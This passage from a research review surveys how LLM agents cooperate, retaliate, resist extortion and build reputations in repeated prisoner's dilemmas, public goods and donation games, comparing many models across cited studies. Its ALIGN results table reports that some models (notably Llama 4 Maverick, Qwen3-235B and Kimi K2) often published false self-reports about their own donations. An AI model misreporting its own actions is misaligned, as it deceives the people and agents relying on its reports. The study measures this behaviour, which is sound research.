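*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) ran a more direct test by giving agents no explicit objective. It tested nine models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, using an adapted version of GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues built in 2024 to study how LLM agents manage a shared resource. Each agent received the rules and its memory of the last three rounds, and faced a scripted opponent that either always cooperated or always defected. In the neutral version, cooperation ranged from 0 per cent for Qwen3-235B to 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Selfish play is therefore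 common even when agents are not told to be selfish. The figures slightly understate how cooperative the models are, since half the opponents never cooperated. A player that always copied its opponent's last move would have cooperated only about half the time.

The researchers then gave the same games a moral setting. In one, the agent runs an AI company and can train its model on data that respects users' privacy or on data that violates it. If 100 new users were available each month, two respectful companies would get 50 each, a lone violator would take 75 and leave 25, and two violators would cause a scandal and get 30 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the ethical choice is obvious. Cooperation rose in all nine models, from 20 to 68 per cent for GPT-4o but only from 0 to 8 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Agents also earned less. GPT-4o's score fell from 80 to 32 on a scale where 100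 is the most an agent could have earned against its opponent's moves.

Three of these studies tested GPT-4o. Its cooperation rate was 96 per cent in Li and Shirado's public goods game, about 20 per cent in CoopEval's version with the same return on contributions, and 20 or 68 per cent in Backmann and colleagues' games, depending on the story. There is no reason to treat any one of these rates, rather than another, as the model's default.

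Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten can change how LLM agents play, though it should not, because the best replies and equilibria stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of scaling on five models. Each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with prison-style penalties that it had to keep low. The researchers multiplied the penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, wrote the prompts in five languages, and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

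The first two columns of numbers below show each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two show how much the cooperation rate changed when the prompt called the agent cooperative instead of selfish.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", penalties of 1 or less | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.45 | −0.22 | +0.21 |
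| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.44 | 0.68 | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.68 | 0.87 | −0.46 | +0.22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.40 | 0.49 | −0.91 | −0.68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.27 | 0.91 | −0.44 | −0.30 |

Changing the units of the penalties moved Grok from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating. When the penalties were small, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at every scale. Han and colleagues offer several possible causes, including the way models process small decimal numbers, but say their design can't separate them. A simple misreading would also produce this reversal. If a model mistook the penalties for rewards, cooperating would seem to earn it the most, and defecting would seem generous. The researchers checked that they had scored the actions correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood the game. For the same model,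 the effect of scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because the Chinese and Arabic versions list penalties and then ask the agent to maximise a reward.

GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite are newer than the OpenAI and Google models in CoopEval, but they and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the small, cheap versions in their makers' ranges. Larger models may well read payoff tables more reliably, which should make them less sensitive to units. Better reading would not make them more cooperative in one-shot games, where an agent that reads the table correctly and follows an order to maximise its points would defect. It should help more with mediators and contracts, where weaker agents lost points mostly by failing to use a good proposal. CoopEval gave every agent the same selfish goal, so it is still unclear whether contracts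 would work as well for agents with other instructions.

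## Can an LLM agent cooperate with a partner without being exploited?

An agent that usually cooperates in repeated games may be returning its partner's cooperation, or it may be cooperating whatever the partner does. Its earnings against a partner who defects show the difference. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used so far, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points a round, mutual defection earns each 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0. Over ten rounds, two cooperators earn 20 points each. An unconditional cooperator facing a constant defector earns 0, and the defector earns 30. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, loses only the first round to the same defector and earns 9 points to the defector's 12.

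Two players who make the same choice earn the same, so a player gains on the other, by 3 points, only in rounds where it defects and the other cooperates. The gap at the end of a match is therefore 3 times the difference in how often the two cooperated, which is 30 points for the unconditional cooperator (3 × 10) and 3 points for tit-for-tat (3 × 1). An agent can cooperate as much as it likes without being exploited, as long as its partner cooperates about as often.

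### Reciprocity and accidents

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and tit-for-tat beat far more elaborate programs. Axelrod traced its success to four properties. It is nice (it never defects first), retaliatory (it defects right after the partner does), forgiving (it cooperates again as soon as the partner does) and clear (a partner can easily work out that cooperating brings cooperation in return). Tit-for-tat can't outscore any partner in a single match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won on total points by reaching mutual cooperation with many different partners.

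Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round, the other player copies that defection, while the first cooperates because its partner cooperated the round before. They then swap roles every round, each earning 3 and 0 in turn, which averages 1.5 instead of the 2 they earned by cooperating. Only another mistake ends the cycle, and it may leave both players defecting constantly.

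Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections. The version entered in the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) forgives 10 per cent of them. More forgiveness ends cycles of retaliation sooner, but too much rewards defection. A partner who defects once gains 1 point, then loses 2 on returning to cooperation unless forgiven, so occasional defection raises the partner's score on average once the chance of forgiveness exceeds one half.

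Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 2 or 3 points and switches otherwise. If one of two such players defects by accident, that player earns 3 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. After one round of mutual defection, which earns each player 1, both switch back to cooperation. However, the same rule makes the strategy cooperate every other round against a partner who always defects.

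| Strategy | Its points against a constant defector | Defector's points | Two copies after one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 30 | continue cooperating |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 12 | retaliate in turn until another accident |
| Generous tit-for-tat (10%) | 8.1 | 13.8 | retaliate nine times on average, then cooperate |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 5 | 20 | defect together once, then cooperate |
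| Grim trigger | 9 | 12 | defect for ever |

### Extortion

A constant defector is easy to recognise. An extortioner cooperates often enough to keep its partner cooperating but takes most of the gains. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that look only at the previous round and yet, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Game theorists call them zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra in the proof. The extortionate kind enforces

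s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P),

where s₁ is the extortioner's long-run average payoff, s₂ is the partner's, and P is the payoff for mutual defection. For every point the partner gains above P, the extortioner gains χ points. With χ = 1 the split is even, and *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* identifies that case with tit-for-tat.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, a benchmark of social behaviour in LLM agents, use an extortioner whose probabilities work out to χ = 3. Their payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for the cooperator, as in most of the experiments below. The extortioner cooperates with probability 0.692 after mutual cooperation and 0.538 after defecting on a cooperator. It never cooperates first or after a round in which the partner defected. If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner's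 long-run rate of cooperation x satisfies

x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x),

so x is about 0.64. The partner then earns 3x, or 1.91 points a round, and the extortioner earns 3x + 5(1 − x), or 3.73. Measured from 1, these are gains of 0.91 and 2.73, a ratio of one to three. The same ratio holds for a partner that cooperates at random half the time.

| Partner cooperates | Partner's points per round | Extortioner's points per round |
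|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 1 |
| half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

If the extortioner will never change, the partner does best by giving in completely, although the extortioner then earns more than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation. Refusing makes sense when the extortioner can learn, because it gets only 1 point a round while the partner holds out and could get 3 by switching to fair play. Compared with giving in, the partner loses 0.91 points a round by holding out and gains 1.09 a round once the extortioner plays fair, so the partner gains overall if the fair period lasts nearly as long as the standoff. *Outlearning extortioners* calls strategies that hold out in this way "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness and cooperation. People facing a fixed program often give in. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform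 generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long and the participants knew that they were playing a computer.

### From GPT-4's grudges to tournaments between models

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), LLMs played repeated two-player games against each other, scripted strategies and people. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma and worse in games that required coordination. But GPT-4 was exceptionally unforgiving, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). After its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating. This protects GPT-4 from exploitation, but it also leads GPT-4 to exploit a partner who is trying to make up for one mistake.

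*Nicer than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2025) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round games against opponents that defected at random at various rates. All three models rarely defected first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 hardly retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, whereas Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. A partner who defects deliberately can exploit the tolerance that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 showed. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 3 and the cooperator 0. A partner who defects in 30 per cent of rounds against a player who never retaliates then averages 2.3 points a round, while the tolerant player averages 1.4. These models are several generations old, so the results mainly show what can go wrong.

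Payne and Alloui-Cros put LLMs into tournaments with ten classical strategies, including all those in the first table except unconditional cooperation. Most tournaments began with 24 players, two of each kind, and after each phase the higher-scoring kinds gained copies while the others lost them. Each LLM's prompt contained the payoffs, the moves so far, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise its total score.

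When that chance was 10 per cent, GPT-4o mini cooperated 15.5 per cent of the time right after a partner exploited it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 3.4 per cent of the time. Both cooperated in about 99 per cent of rounds that followed mutual cooperation. Both models therefore reciprocated, but GPT-4o mini was more generous.

When the chance of a match ending after each round rose to 75 per cent, Gemini's cooperation rate fell to 2 per cent. GPT-4o mini's rose to 96 per cent, and selection had eliminated it by the third phase. Future cooperation was worth too little to deter defection, because δ was only 0.25 and the earlier grim trigger calculation gives a threshold of δ = 1/2 for these payoffs. Three quarters of matches ended after the first round, so retaliating more would hardly have helped GPT-4o mini, and its only protection was to stop cooperating in that round.

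In a final tournament, where each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round, Claude 3 Haiku joined GPT-4o mini, Gemini, a program that estimates its opponent's strategy, and a random player. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating 63 per cent of the time after being exploited, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for Gemini. It still finished with five copies, compared with three for GPT-4o mini and six for Gemini. Forgiveness was fairly safe here because all three LLMs cooperated in more than 90 per cent of rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences in the final counts may be due to chance.

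The study describes these patterns as the models' strategic fingerprints. That seems fair for Gemini, at least within the study, because it was the harsher model throughout. But GPT-4o mini's rate of forgiveness tripled between the first tournament and the last, although the payoffs and the chance of the game ending were the same. A rate measured in a tournament depends on who exploited the model and what had happened before, as well as on the model itself.

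### What models do after being exploited

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided this problem by asking about each situation separately. Their prompt described a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the options labelled L and R, and stated what both players had done in the previous round. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The answers define a strategy, which can be used to calculate how the model would fare against opponents it never played.

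The five models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. All of them always cooperated after mutual cooperation. After being exploited, Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 and the other four always defected. The models differed widely after mutual defection, which matters for protection because a constant defector soon produces that situation. The last two columns below are for a ten-round match against a constant defector, calculated from the recorded answers. Two cooperators would earn 30 points each.

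| Model | Cooperates in first round (of 50) | After being exploited | After mutual defection | Model's points | Defector's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 0 | 21 | 6.7 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 28 | 5.3 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5 | 30 |

Claude retaliates once, forgives, and is exploited again, so the defector alternates between earning 5 points and 1. The defector ends with the same total it would have earned by cooperating, while Claude earns 5 points instead of 30. GPT-5, whose strategy Pal and colleagues place between Claude's and win-stay-lose-shift, would do about the same. Pal and colleagues class Claude's strategy as a "partner" in an endless game, because it cooperates fully with a copy of itself and no opponent can earn more against it than the copy does. An opponent can still greatly reduce the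 score of a player using such a strategy without earning any less itself.

Defecting on Claude becomes profitable when the game may end, because the defector earns the 5 points before the 1. If the game has a 50% chance of ending after each round, a constant defector expects 7.3 points and a cooperator expects 6. Claude kept the same strategy when the prompt stated that probability. GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less in shorter games, as they should in theory. Llama switched to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned any chance of the game ending, however small.

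An agent that saw the whole match would probably notice that its partner had never cooperated. When Pal and colleagues described the previous two rounds to Claude instead of one, it defected even after mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before that. The table is therefore best read as showing a risk for agents with short memories.

Claude's strategy also won 12 of 15 tournaments among the five inferred strategies. But its opponents nearly always cooperated first and kept cooperating with a cooperator. The tournaments therefore rewarded quick recovery from an occasional defection and didn't test the strategy against a persistent exploiter.

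A single sentence in the prompt changed most of these strategies. When told to maximise their own points, Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defected, while Llama played grim trigger. When told to think about fair outcomes, all five models cooperated after mutual defection. CoopEval's agents received a similar selfish instruction but still achieved 77% of the possible gains in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the effect must depend on the rest of the prompt or on the models.

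Pal and colleagues also ran actual ten-round matches between the models and told them the number of rounds. Every model except GPT-5 cooperated to the end. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every match, when nobody could retaliate, and never earlier. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found similar differences among 25 models in 38 games. Anthropic's frontier models cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds, while the newest Google models cooperated until punishment was impossible and then always defected. These habits changed between versions, with cooperation over four generations falling from 50 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's models and rising from 8 to 57 per cent among Google's.

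Models seem to protect themselves better when they write a whole strategy in advance. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that four models produced under aggressive, cooperative or neutral instructions. Claude 4.6's neutral strategies cooperated 28.7 per cent of the time with its aggressive ones, which cooperated 28.6 per cent of the time in return. The two rates were also within 0.1 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini. By the rule at the start of this section, the aggressors gained almost nothing over their partners. The neutral strategies cooperated at least 94 per cent of the time with cooperative ones. These matches contained no accidents, so they don't show whether the strategies could recover from one.

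### Do models resist extortion?

SODE tests five small open models against four zero-determinant opponents, two extortionate and two generous. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each opponent. The first column of numbers below is the model's cooperation rate against the generous opponents minus its rate against the extortioners. The second is the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after being exploited, which measures retaliation. The last column comes from a group test described below.

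| Model | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after being exploited | Change when cooperators join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | +0.53 | +0.93 | +0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B (reasoning) | +0.33 | +0.47 | +0.12 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (reasoning) | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | +0.14 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 | −0.12 |

Llama cooperated more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, and more with extortioners than with generous partners. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and attribute it to ordinary instruction-tuned models but not to reasoning models. This contrast rests on very few models, and not all of them fit it well. Gemma retaliated a little, and Olmo, a reasoning model, treated its opponents almost alike.

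When the reasoning models retaliated against extortion, their matches ended up near mutual defection, which gives 1 point a round. An unconditional cooperator would have scored about 1.9 a round against the stronger extortioner. SODE's opponents never learn, so retaliating could not make them play more fairly. The test therefore shows whether a model resists extortion, but a model that resists scores fewer points than one that gives in.

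Qwen's written reasoning also suggests that it wasn't holding out for better terms. It often estimated the chance p that the opponent would cooperate, compared 3p expected points for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting, and concluded that defection was better. This reasoning is correct for a single round, but in a repeated game, p in later rounds depends on what the player does now. Against the more generous of SODE's two generous opponents, a player that always defected would earn about 2.2 points a round, while one that cooperated would earn 3.

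Jung and colleagues tried reminding only two models, Qwen and Llama, that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. The reminder widened the gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous opponents and with extortionate ones from 0.53 to 0.80. Qwen's cooperation with generous opponents became high and steady, and it still stopped cooperating with extortionate ones. The reminder did almost nothing for Llama. Qwen, at least, could already tell the two kinds of opponent apart, but the default prompt failed to bring this out.

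In Jung and colleagues' group test, five copies of a model play each other in pairs for ten rounds without knowing who is who. In one version, two of the five have instructions to cooperate, retaliate only mildly and forgive. With those two present, the other three copies of Qwen and DeepSeek cooperated more, while those of Llama and Gemma cooperated less, possibly because they were taking advantage of the two cooperators. Jung and colleagues present the test as a measure of resilience against exploitative minorities, but the minority it adds is cooperative. How well a cooperative group of these models would withstand a few committed exploiters remains untested.

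### Adapting to a partner or following a habit

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) put a free-rider into groups playing a game in which habit and calculation lead to different choices. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. They keep what they don't contribute, but if the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their savings with probability p. If each player contributes an equal share of 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p). The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 when p is above it.

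Four of the five models tested contributed nearly the same amount at every risk above zero, and four contributed even at zero risk, when there was no loss to prevent. Human groups in the original experiment did respond to risk, reaching the target half the time when p was 0.9 and never when it was 0.1. The first two columns of numbers show each model's contributions at zero risk in groups of its own copies, first with the ordinary prompt and then with a neutral one saying that only its own cash payoff mattered. The other two show its contributions alongside five scripted partners who never contributed, first in total and then only those made after the target had become unreachable.

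| Model | Zero risk | Zero risk, selfish goal stated | Beside five free-riders | Of which after the target was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 29.9 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 30.7 | 11.1 |

All contributions made alongside free-riders were wasted, but a model could not have known this at first, and a few early contributions are a reasonable way to find out what the others will do. Claude, GPT and Gemini stopped contributing once the history showed that the target was out of reach. Qwen and Grok contributed about three quarters of their money, and Qwen contributed more when its partners gave nothing than when it played with copies of itself. Some of this may be due to poor arithmetic, because the prompt listed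 all past contributions but not the running total.

Most of the models respond to their partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions across the games with fixed partners, while risk, alone or in combination with the partner, explained at most 5 per cent. For a player who always made the best reply, risk would have explained half the variation. The models played 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all of those the best reply was the equal share they tend to contribute anyway.

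A single free-rider could make a group miss its target if the other agents followed the habit exactly. Qwen usually paid 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen's earlier payments gave no warning, and after the final round it was too late for the Gemini agents to respond. Groups of Claude agents paid slightly more than necessary, so they could make up for a missed payment. Generous agents could also be exploited. Claude, Gemini and GPT paid less as the number of generous Grok agents in a group rose, and Grok earned less than every model it was paired with.

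Comparison with human data shows that a group average can hide a lot about individual behaviour. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed LLM agents in the networks of an earlier human experiment, where each player makes one choice per round that applies to all their neighbours. Of nine open models, Llama 4 came closest to the human average. On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and Llama 4 in 29 per cent. Cooperation declined early and then levelled off in both groups.

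Cooperation rates varied more among people than among the agents, with standard deviations of 17 and 7 percentage points respectively. On the grid, the agents' response after a defection to the number of neighbours who had cooperated also ran in the opposite direction to the human one. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some of the statistics closer to the human data but did not correct these responses. The agents' narrower spread of cooperation rates means that a group of copies of one model contains fewer habitual defectors and steadfast cooperators, so exploitation is easier to avoid there than in a human group with a similar average.

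## Can LLM agents build reputations and act on them?

An agent whose partners keep changing can't protect itself by retaliating, so it has to rely on their reputations. In CoopEval, showing agents their partners' recent moves raised cooperation less than any other mechanism, and adding more detail did not help. This is partly because a list of past moves is hard to judge.

### The donation game

In each round of the donation game, players meet in random pairs, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can give up c to give the recipient a larger amount b, or do nothing. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't help the donor in return. Helping is worthwhile only if later donors treat the helper better because of it.

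Image scoring is the simplest way to arrange this. A player's score rises when the player helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help recipients whose score is above some threshold. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score, and suppose that donors also help anyone whose score they don't know. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a player who always helps earns b − c. A player who never helps gives up nothing and receives b only from donors who don't know its score, so it earns (1 − q)b. Helping earns more when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) gives this as the condition for image scoring to withstand free-riders.

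If helping takes c = 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient b = 5, a helper earns 4 points. A free-rider earns 2.5 if donors recognise it half the time, but 4.5 if they recognise it only a tenth of the time. Helping earns more than free-riding when q, the probability that donors recognise a free-rider, is above 0.2. If b is only 2, q must be above 0.5. Large populations and sparse contacts lower q, and gossip can raise it.

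The delay before a donor benefits also affects cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse players who alternate between donor and recipient and whose actions everyone can see. A donor gives up c now and receives b a round later, so when each round counts γ times as much as the one before, cooperation can last only if γ ≥ c/b. If donors also know only a fraction q of the scores, the same calculation gives qγ ≥ c/b.

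### Why a bare score is not enough

Suppose Dan never helps anyone, and a single refusal puts a player below the threshold. Ann knows Dan's score and refuses to help him, so her own score falls. Ben, the next donor to meet Ann, sees her low score and refuses to help her. Ann saved 1 point by refusing Dan but lost 5 as a result. Ben's score has now fallen too, although both he and Ann only followed the rule.

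Ann would have done better to help Dan, as would anyone else whose score is public. But if everyone helps Dan, he has no reason to change. Vallinder and Hughes describe how helping defectors can undo cooperation over time. While there are no defectors, image scorers and players who help everyone earn the same, so nothing prevents unconditional helpers from spreading. Once they are common, defectors can thrive again. The unconditional helpers are second-order free-riders, because they leave it to others to refuse to help defectors.

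The remedy is to consider the recipient's reputation when judging the donor. The table shows the rating each action receives under three rules, with image scoring reduced to two grades.

| The donor | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| helps a good player | good | good | good |
| refuses a good player | bad | bad | bad |
| helps a bad player | good | good | bad |
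| refuses a bad player | bad | good | good |

Under either of the last two rules, Ann keeps her good reputation after refusing Dan, and Ben helps her. Stern judging also penalises anyone who helps Dan, which removes the advantage of helping everyone. Both rules belong to the "leading eight", the norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found can maintain cooperation when every reputation is either good or bad. Under all eight, donors should refuse to help bad recipients, and good donors who refuse them keep their good reputation.

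These rules work well when everyone agrees on who is good. Suppose instead that observers form their own opinions and occasionally misread an action. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about the donor, because whatever the donor does, one of them approves and the other doesn't. Two observers who agree about the recipient will disagree about the donor if exactly one of them misreads the action. Let d be the share of players about whom two observers disagree, and e the chance that exactly one of them misreads an action. After everyone has been a donor again, the new share is

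d′ = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e.

d rises towards one half, however small e is. If each observer misreads 1 per cent of actions, e is about 0.02, and d reaches a quarter after about 17 updates. At one half, opinions are no better than coin flips, and a player who always refuses has as good a reputation as one who always helps. Simple standing is more robust to errors because it always counts helping as good, so two observers who disagree about a player will agree again once they both see that player help someone.

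### Records of past donations

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether LLM agents would develop a rule for judging each other without being given one. Twelve agents each write a one-sentence strategy before the game. They start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds, without knowing how many there will be. A donor can give up any amount, and the recipient gets twice as much. No pair meets twice. The donor sees what the recipient gave when it was last a donor, what the player who received that gift had given in the round before, and so on, up to three rounds back. After the game, the richer half survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continues for ten generations.

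Three models each played five runs. On average, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents became richer over the generations. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent a generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. When donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of a recipient's, Claude's agents became richer still, and Gemini's became poorer.

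Even Claude's agents failed to build up cooperation in two of the five runs. In those two, the first generation gave away 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity, much as grim trigger spreads only if enough players already use it. Five runs are too few to tell whether such a minimum exists or where it lies.

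Shortening the record from three donations to one weakened the growth of cooperation for Claude and removed it for Gemini, the opposite of what CoopEval found with newer models. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the longer record may help agents tell a justified refusal from a selfish one, or estimate how generous the population is. A strategy that one of Claude's agents wrote in the tenth generation seems to do the second. It takes a weighted average of the three donations (76 per cent for the recipient's own, 19 and 5 per cent for the earlier two), adds 19 percentage points, and applies some limits. Suppose the recipient last gave 30 per cent and the earliest donation in the record was 50 per cent. The strategy gives the recipient about 60 per cent if its donation went to someone who had just donated 80 per cent, but 44 per cent if it went to someone who had donated nothing. A standing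 rule would do the reverse, because giving little to a miser is easier to justify.

The experimenters supply the history, which is always accurate and which no agent could have compiled from its own encounters. After the first round, q is therefore 1 for a recipient's most recent donation and 0 for its older ones.

### Scores, gossip and the choice of partner

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepuNet, a multi-agent system in which agents rate each other. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner in words and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It then decides whether it wants to meet that partner again and whether to gossip about it. An agent that hears gossip updates its own score for the player being discussed and may drop that player as a partner. Each agent also keeps a score for how it thinks others see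 it.

Agents that can choose their partners can punish defectors without defecting themselves. In Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting on a cooperator. A player who exploits one partner and can then find only other defectors to play with earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. After two rounds it has 6 points, the same as players who cooperated with each other, and from the third round it is behind them.

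Twenty GPT-4o mini agents played this game and two others. In one, agents chose whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the other, a trustee proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment and could later break the agreement. The table shows the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
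|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputations but no gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip but no reputations | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Gossip added only 2 to 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from agents remembering their own past partners and choosing whom to meet again, which is closer to direct reciprocity than to a reputation among strangers. In the energy-saving game, where Ren and colleagues analysed the gossip, about 90 per cent of it was positive, so it gave agents little warning about bad partners.

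Some of the 20 agents were instructed to put collective welfare first, and the others to favour their own gain. Cooperation collapsed in this same mixed population without RepuNet, so the altruists alone were not enough to sustain it. But cooperative clusters could form around them, and the main experiments don't show whether RepuNet would work without altruists.

### Public gossip among self-interested agents

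Zhu and colleagues object to both kinds of outside help: the altruists in RepuNet and the central access to histories in Vallinder and Hughes's game. In their system, ALIGN, every agent is told to maximise its own long-run payoff. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and it then writes a message in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. All messages go into a permanent log that everyone can read.

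Nine agents play the donation game with c = 1, b = 5 and γ = 0.99, and no pair meets twice. The experimenters stop the game after 36 rounds but tell the agents that it continues indefinitely, except in the version with a known end. The first three columns of numbers show how often donors helped. The last two come from a version in which donors can also publish reports on their own actions, and show how often donors helped and how often their reports were true.

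| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip and self-reports | True self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
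| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini behaved almost exactly as the theory recommends, helping when a good reputation had lasting value and refusing when it had none. They also helped more when the future counted for more. At γ = 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, they helped 0 and 1 per cent of the time respectively, and at γ = 0.5 they helped 80 and 97 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini always helped at both values. Li and Shirado had found that reasoning made models more selfish, but their main tests were one-shot games, where reputation can't matter. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning makes models follow the incentives more closely, whether those favour helping or refusing.

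The other models were less consistent. With gossip, Kimi, Qwen and Gemini had standard errors between 0.16 and 0.24 over five runs each. Removing a step in which agents reflect on their experience raised Gemini's rate from 0.60 to 0.98 and lowered Qwen's from 0.69 to 0. In a version of the game where both players choose at once, as in a prisoner's dilemma, Llama with gossip cooperated only 17 per cent of the time.

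ALIGN did much better than the reputation rules in CoopEval, but a good reputation was also worth more in ALIGN. The recipient gained five times what the donor gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, and the log never expired. Recipients also read in their prompts that their message "may affect how others treat the donor later", which is a strong hint about how the system is meant to work.

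The wording of the messages seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a signal of 1 or 0 and didn't tell agents what these meant, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after learning that 1 was positive, several models did worse than with full messages.

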